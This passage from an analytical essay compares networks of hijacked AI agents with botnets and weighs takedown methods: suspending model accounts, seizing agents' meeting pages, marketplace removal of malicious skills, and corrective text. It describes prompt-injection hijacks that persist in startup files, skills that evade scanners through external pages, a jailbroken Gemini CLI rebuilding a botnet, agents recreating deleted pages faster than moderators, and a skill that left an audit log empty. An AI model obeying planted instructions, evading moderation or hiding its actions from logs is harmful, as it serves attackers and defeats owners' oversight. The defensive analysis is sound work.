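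The instruction could still spread, because one agent can pass it to several others. However, the surviving versions would be the ones that agents were most willing to repeat, and these might no longer contain the attacker's task. Agents that shared a link or a marketplace skill did much better, averaging 4.1 and 4.8 steps respectively, because the text stayed the same. But the network then depended on a page or skill that its host could remove.

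A hijacking can survive a restart because agents reread their startup files. In 90 further trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted each hijacked agent five times, and the instruction was still in the file every time. The agents carried out the task after 78 to 90 percent of restarts, depending on the route. In this respect, a hijacked agent is more like a PC infected with Conficker, which survives restarts, than a camera infected with Mirai, which a restart removes.

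However, five restarts in a laboratory are too short a test to show whether a hijack would last through months of ordinary use. In Rehberger's demonstration, one hijacked agent stopped obeying and another detected the planted text. Owners may also replace an agent's model, and the new model may respond to the same text differently.

### Amodei's warning and the cost of computation

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI agents working as a swarm might seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within six to 12 months. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that Amodei gave few specifics and seemed to extrapolate from the investigation of OpenAI's agents that hacked Hugging Face. Those agents were being tested with some of their safety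 systems switched off.

Several security specialists were unconvinced. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it has so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that nobody had explained how to get from the concept to reality.

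Others thought a swarm could do great damage without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said agents could cause harm worldwide by breaking into just a handful of popular software suppliers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti argued that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. This seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than Amodei's.

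The most useful objection came from Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. He said that a swarm of agents is under a clear constraint that botnets have never had. A conventional botnet costs its operator little once it is running, but a swarm needs models and computing power. If the agents use a commercial model, the provider can see what they are doing and cut them off. If they use an open-weight model, no provider can cut them off, but the attackers have to pay for the computing.

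Lee's argument is strong for commercial models. The attackers needn't pay for these either, since a hijacked agent runs on its owner's account, but heavy use is hard to hide. An infected PC adds a little to an electricity bill, whereas Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes stolen access that cost victims hundreds of thousands in cloud bills. An owner who gets a bill like that will investigate, even if the provider hasn't noticed.

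The part about open-weight models is weaker, because attackers can steal computing power too. Guan and colleagues had shown this three months earlier with a worm that ran its model on its victims' GPUs, so each new victim cost the attacker nothing. Sysdig, a cloud security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet, and in June 2026 it saw an attacker use exposed models to run an automated hacking tool.

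The need for stolen computing power still limits a network of hijacked agents in a way it never limited botnets. Guan and colleagues' model needed a GPU with about 80 gigabytes of memory. Millions of such GPUs exist, but most home computers, routers and cameras don't have one, and many of the exposed Ollama servers probably don't either. Agents on weaker machines would depend on the few machines that could run the model, much as Sality's bots depended on super peers. Those GPUs are expensive, and their owners have good reason to watch for unauthorized use.

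## Which takedown methods would work against hijacked agents?

Each main botnet takedown method has a counterpart for AI agents. Cutting agents off from their models could work better than seizing a command server, because an agent can't do anything without a model. Removing what the attacker planted looks harder than removing malware from a bot, since it may be a few sentences in a file the owner wants to keep. Nobody seems to have taken down a network of hijacked agents yet, so most of the evidence comes from malicious add-ons and from malware that used AI services.

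| Method against botnets | Counterpart for agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing command servers | Model providers close or suspend accounts | The account usually belongs to the victim |
| Peer-list poisoning and sinkholes | Defenders close or take over the pages where agents get messages | Agents may work out what happened and go elsewhere |
| Uninstalling the malware | Owners delete planted text, add-ons and altered settings | No single command removes all of these |
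| Warning owners through internet providers | Model providers warn their customers | Nobody has a customer list for open-weight models |

### Closing accounts at the model provider

An agent stops as soon as it loses its model, whereas a Sality bot keeps running without its operator because its whole program is on the victim's computer. Only a few companies run the most widely used models, and they receive everything their customers' agents read, including planted instructions, so they see much more than defenders running a botnet sinkhole do. A provider that knew the wording of a planted instruction could search for it in other customers' requests, as far as its privacy rules allowed.

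Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes the closest thing to a test of this method. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders investigated a network that intruders had been in for several months. They found malware that used OpenAI's Assistants service, which developers used to build custom agents, as a mailbox. The operator left encrypted orders there, and the malware collected them, carried them out and posted the results. Microsoft told OpenAI, which disabled an access key and its account. Any copy of the malware that carried that key would have immediately lost access to the mailbox.

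But SesameOp never used OpenAI's models. The case shows that a provider can close a channel for orders, much like seizing a command server. But the malware stayed on the victim's machines until somebody removed it. Such traffic also blends in well because plenty of legitimate programs contact OpenAI. Microsoft therefore suggests listing which programs on a network do so, and how often, then looking for any that have no reason to.

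The SesameOp account apparently belonged to the attacker, but a hijacked agent normally runs on its owner's account, so closing the account would also stop the work the owner wants done. A provider could suspend the account until the owner has cleaned the agent, but an impatient owner might switch to another provider and keep using the same infected files. Like the stop command that the FBI sent to Coreflood's bots, a suspension would allow time for a clean-up but would not remove the infection.

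Suppose a network has 10,000 hijacked agents, and 80 percent of them use hosted models, which a provider runs. If the providers find and stop 90 percent of those 8,000 agents, the 800 they miss and the 2,000 on open-weight models remain, or 2,800 in all. Even perfect detection would leave the 2,000. If the remaining 2,800 kept spreading the instruction and their number grew by 10 percent a day, there would be more than 10,000 again after two weeks.

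These numbers are invented, and the most important one is the share of agents on open-weight models. Attackers who run their own agents can increase that share by choosing such models. Sabin reports that in several cases Anthropic saw malicious users switch to open-weight models after running into Claude's safeguards. Attackers who hijack other people's agents have less control over the share, because the owners chose the models. Owners who run open-weight models may also notice the extra load on their hardware.

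### Taking over the places where agents get messages

Some hijacked agents get their instructions from a web page. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which researchers at the company Air Security gained control of more than 26,000 agents. They published a skill whose files were harmless but told agents to consult a documentation page that the researchers controlled. The researchers later put their instructions on that page. Every scanner that checked the skill had passed it.

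Anyone who took over that page could have steered the same 26,000 agents, so a defender could have used it as a sinkhole. Air Security scanned 142,836 published skills and found the same weakness in 17,822 of them, which rely on outside instructions that somebody could change. Those skills account for 6.7 million installations.

Criminals have also built networks with an obvious centre. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a skill called letssendit that had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator planned to buy a new token cheaply, give some to the agents, and then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. The scheme ran through one website, so blocking that site would have stopped it. Unit 42 gives no count of the agents that joined.

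Taking down one website can disable many malicious skills at once, but the effect may be limited. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills that sent people to the same fake download page. The hosting company Vercel had taken the page offline by 9 February 2026. But according to Unit 42, the server that supplied the malware was still in use in May, more than three months after researchers first exposed it. The attackers could put up another page and keep using the same server.

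Peer-list poisoning requires peer lists, which agents may not keep. Agents that meet on a message board are more like Storm's bots, whose shared directory researchers flooded with false entries. False messages might work on agents too, since agents on OpenAI's board sometimes misled one another. But defenders can only guess how an agent will interpret a false message, whereas a bot responds to a false entry the same way every time. False messages could also mislead innocent agents that read them.

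Agents can also respond to a closure in ways a bot can't. On DSEWiki they made backup pages faster than a moderator could delete the originals, and the posting seems to have ended only when OpenAI shut the agents down. Quietly taking over a meeting place is therefore probably better than deleting it, because the agents keep coming back and defenders can record which accounts and addresses they use before acting. If the agents have several meeting places, defenders have to take them all at the same time, as they did with Glassworm's channels.

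### What happened when OpenClaw's marketplace removed malicious skills

The best test so far of whether defenders can remove planted instructions began on 1 February 2026, when Koi Security reported finding 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace. Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* soon raised the count to at least 1,184, and Li and colleagues report that only twelve accounts had published them, one of which published 677.

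ClawHub's operators removed many skills, but Antiy found that they had missed some. Others came back. Snyk, another security company, reported that after ClawHub removed one skill on 3 February, a variant with a slightly different name collected nearly 100 installations.

OpenClaw then began scanning every skill on ClawHub with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. It blocked downloads of skills flagged as malicious and rechecked the rest daily. It also warned that this was "not a silver bullet", because text that persuades an agent to misbehave may not resemble known malware. The attackers adapted almost immediately. OpenSourceMalware believes the 40 skills that pointed to a fake download page were a response to the scans, since the skills themselves no longer contained anything malicious.

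Skills that ClawHub had deleted also stayed in a public copy of the marketplace on GitHub, and people who downloaded that copy still got them. OpenSourceMalware says it raised the problem with OpenClaw several times. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that the marketplace's public Git history, probably the same copy, was no longer available by the end of the study.

In May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Another security company had publicly exposed one of them in March. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the associated accounts after Unit 42 reported them, so deletion was easy once someone had found the skills and told OpenClaw.

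Finding them is getting harder as the marketplace grows. ClawHub had 65,175 skills in June, nearly twice as many as in March. Xiong and Zhang compared the results of its three scanners on the 61,990 skills checked by all three, and the results differed for 23,702 (38 percent). Two people with security experience also reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught about 61 percent of the skills the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst caught 22 percent.

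The reviewers were looking for anything that deserved further inspection, so the scanners may do better on outright malware. The sample also came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could fully verify. Still, given these results, the 90 percent in the invented example seems optimistic. If providers found 61 percent of the hijacked agents on hosted models, they would miss about 3,100 instead of 800.

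### Copies that a marketplace can't recall

A campaign on a different marketplace, skills.sh, shows how quickly malicious skills can be removed. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a family of skills that imitated those of a popular AI tool and stole passwords and access keys. People began installing the skills on 5 July 2026, while they were still harmless, and the attacker added the malicious instructions on 11 July. Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub took no more than 12 hours to remove everything Zenity Labs had reported.

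The marketplace's counters had reached 1.7 million installations by then, but one person can install several skills, or the same skill more than once, and Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people were affected. The skills stayed up for about three weeks. The same attacker had also put two malicious packages on PyPI, the main library of Python software, where researchers caught one in under two hours and the other in under an hour. Older software libraries evidently have better defences, and skill marketplaces could copy some of those defences.

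Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove the copies people have already installed. A skill is a folder of files on the user's computer, and Li and colleagues point out that the standard for skills includes no way to recall it. Copies can also survive on websites that reproduce the marketplace's listings. A cleaned agent could find one of these copies and pick up the same instructions again.

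Ordinary software has a similar problem. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that many malicious modules for the programming language Go could still be downloaded from Go's distribution service long after their GitHub pages had disappeared. The service keeps copies so that developers' programs don't break when somebody deletes a project, but this also keeps malware available.

Deleting the skill from the computer may not be enough either, because it may already have added instructions to the agent's memory files. Unit 42 describes skills from the early ClawHub campaigns that set up scheduled jobs, which kept running after the owner removed the skill. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a study of 703 malicious skills found on ClawHub, includes one that made the agent fetch and run the attacker's code in every later session, even if the owner never used the skill again.

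Of these 703 skills, 607 (86 percent) looked harmless but required the user or the agent to install a fake extra program first. Clean-up therefore means removing ordinary malware, which an antivirus program may find, as well as planted text, which it probably won't. OX Security found that even a common way of uninstalling the OpenClaw agent could leave folders on the computer that may contain settings and secret keys.

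An owner who has run a malicious skill therefore has to delete it, check the agent's memory, settings and scheduled jobs, scan the computer, and replace any passwords the agent could read. Zenity Labs advises treating both the agent and its computer as compromised if the malicious code ran.

One advantage for defenders is that people can read planted text. An owner with an earlier copy of the agent's files can compare the two to see what changed. Li and colleagues say that programs could already monitor memory and settings files for unauthorised changes with little overhead. Restoring the earlier copy would remove the planted text along with anything the agent had legitimately learned since, but most owners would probably accept that loss.

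The botnet record suggests that automatic removal would work best, since Conficker's victims were slow to clean their machines. The makers of agent programs could help by having each agent check its installed skills against a list of known malicious ones. OpenClaw's announcement of its scanning covers downloads and warnings but doesn't mention recalling installed skills. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many ClawHavoc victims have cleaned their agents, so the cleanup rate can't be compared with Conficker's.

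### Reaching the owner

A model provider already has its customers' email addresses, so it could usually warn the owner of a hijacked agent without going through an internet provider. If the customer is a software company with thousands of users behind one account, the model provider would have to ask the company to pass on the warning.

Marketplaces are of limited help because they count installations but may not know who made them, which is why Zenity Labs could not say how many victims there were. For agents on open-weight models, defenders would have to work through internet providers and hosting companies, as with botnets. If an agent's address belongs to a rented server in a data centre, the hosting company would know the customer.

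A warning also has to persuade the owner to act. In the Mirai trial, quarantine did this much better than email. The closest equivalent to quarantine is suspending the account, because the agent stops and the owner has to find out why. Suspension would probably work better than a message, though nobody seems to have run a trial with agents. Some people also let an agent sort their inbox, so a hijacked agent might read an emailed warning before its owner does.

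Logs could help the owner find out when the hijacking happened and what the agent did afterwards. Many agents record the pages they read and the commands they run, which is more than most infected PCs do. But Li and colleagues describe a February 2026 demonstration in which a malicious skill copied an entire software project to an outside server and left the audit log empty.

### How much a six-minute rebuild matters

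TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, published by Trend Micro in July 2026, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who ran a small botnet with Google's Gemini CLI. The criminal moved to a new server on 23 March. According to the report's timeline, the criminal told the agent at 12:42 UTC to study a migration guide that the agent had helped to write, and the new server was running by 12:48.

The botnet, which was entirely in one dental clinic, took much longer to recover. When the criminal came back from a break at 14:20, the agent reported that no infected computers had connected. At 15:12 it worked out that their traffic was split between the old server and the new one, and asked the criminal to switch off the old one. At 15:22, two hours and 40 minutes after the start, it confirmed that all the bots were back.

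Nobody had taken the botnet down before what Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* calls a rebuild. Firewalls and antivirus programs had begun to block the bots' connections, but the criminal still controlled the old server. Traffic was split between the old and new servers, which suggests that the bots were contacting an address that led to both. If police had seized the old server and that address, the agent could have set up a new server just as quickly, but the bots would probably not have found it.

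TrendAI concludes that takedowns still work but lose impact when attackers can rebuild faster than defenders can respond. This is true of takedowns that only remove servers. Suppose police can seize a botnet's server once a week. The botnet is offline 43 percent of the time if the operator needs three days to replace the server, but less than 2 percent of the time if the operator needs two hours and 40 minutes.

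Fast rebuilding matters much less if the operator loses the bots and has to infect computers again, as Emotet's slow recovery showed. An AI agent might speed up reinfection too, but this case provides no evidence that it would. The criminal asked Gemini for a program that would spread by itself through a network, and Gemini refused.

TrendAI recommends combining any server removal with blocking at the network level and watching for bots that try to reconnect. Sinkholes already do much of this. Defenders also have a new target in the operator's agent, which ran on Google's model, so Google could close the account. But the criminal could then give the same instructions to another model, perhaps one with open weights.

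A network with no operator would be harder to take down. If hijacked agents lost their meeting place, a capable one might set up another, and the others might find it. Closing meeting places would then achieve little without also suspending accounts and cleaning files.

### Who may correct a stranger's agent?

A defender could try to clear a hijacked agent the same way the attacker hijacked it, by putting text where the agent will read it. The defender might tell the agent to delete the planted instruction and alert its owner. Air Security's researchers could presumably have sent this message to all 26,000 agents they controlled. But such a message would itself be a prompt injection, and it would change files on a stranger's computer.

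Courts approved the commands that stopped Coreflood and deleted PlugX, but there seems to be no public ruling on whether corrective text should be treated differently. The answer may depend on what the text does. The owner of a website can surely delete a malicious message from it, and replacing the message with a warning is only slightly different. An instruction to delete files is much more like a removal command, and a defender who sent one without legal authority would take a considerable risk, even with good intentions.

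Corrective text would also be harder to test than PlugX's self-delete command, which the FBI could test in advance because it triggered a fixed function in the malware. The text would reach agents with different models and permissions, and some might delete the wrong file or report success without deleting anything. It would work best on agents that readily follow strangers' instructions, which are also the agents most likely to be hijacked again.

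Companies are in the best position to act across borders, because they don't need a warrant from each country to act on their own systems. A model provider can suspend an account under its terms of service wherever the customer lives, and a marketplace can delete a skill for everyone at once. But the company then decides whose agent stops working. It may make a mistake, and the owner may be able to appeal only to that company.

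Police can coordinate through Europol and Eurojust, as they did against Emotet, but changing files on victims' computers would still need a legal basis in each country, as it did with PlugX. Existing powers may also fit poorly. Germany's law on removal commands, for example, covers a named piece of malware, and it is unclear whether a paragraph of English in an agent's memory file counts as malware.

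Official guidance so far is mostly for organisations that build or use agents. The most substantial example is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom helped to write. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced its release on 30 April. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

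Several of its recommendations would make a clean-up easier. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and the organisation should keep a register of its agents, regularly check it against the agents that are running, and refuse access to any that aren't listed. Organisations should keep logs that agents cannot alter, be able to return an agent to a known good state, and rehearse what to do if somebody takes one over. An organisation that did all this could find and reset a hijacked agent much faster than a typical PC owner finds and removes an infection.

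The guidance also recommends that agents require signed commands. This would make hijacking harder, but agents that strictly followed the rule would also ignore corrective text from a well-meaning stranger. Owners would then have to clean their agents themselves or authorize someone else in advance.

In a short passage on "rogue agents", the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come close to describing a leaderless network. They warn that one compromised agent could pass malicious plans directly to others, leading to coordinated misbehaviour that is "difficult to attribute and contain." They recommend sharing information about such threats with the major AI developers and with governments, but they don't say who should act if the agents belong to thousands of different people. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a home computer probably has no register of agents and no incident plan,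 and their guidance doesn't make any outside body responsible for the cleanup.
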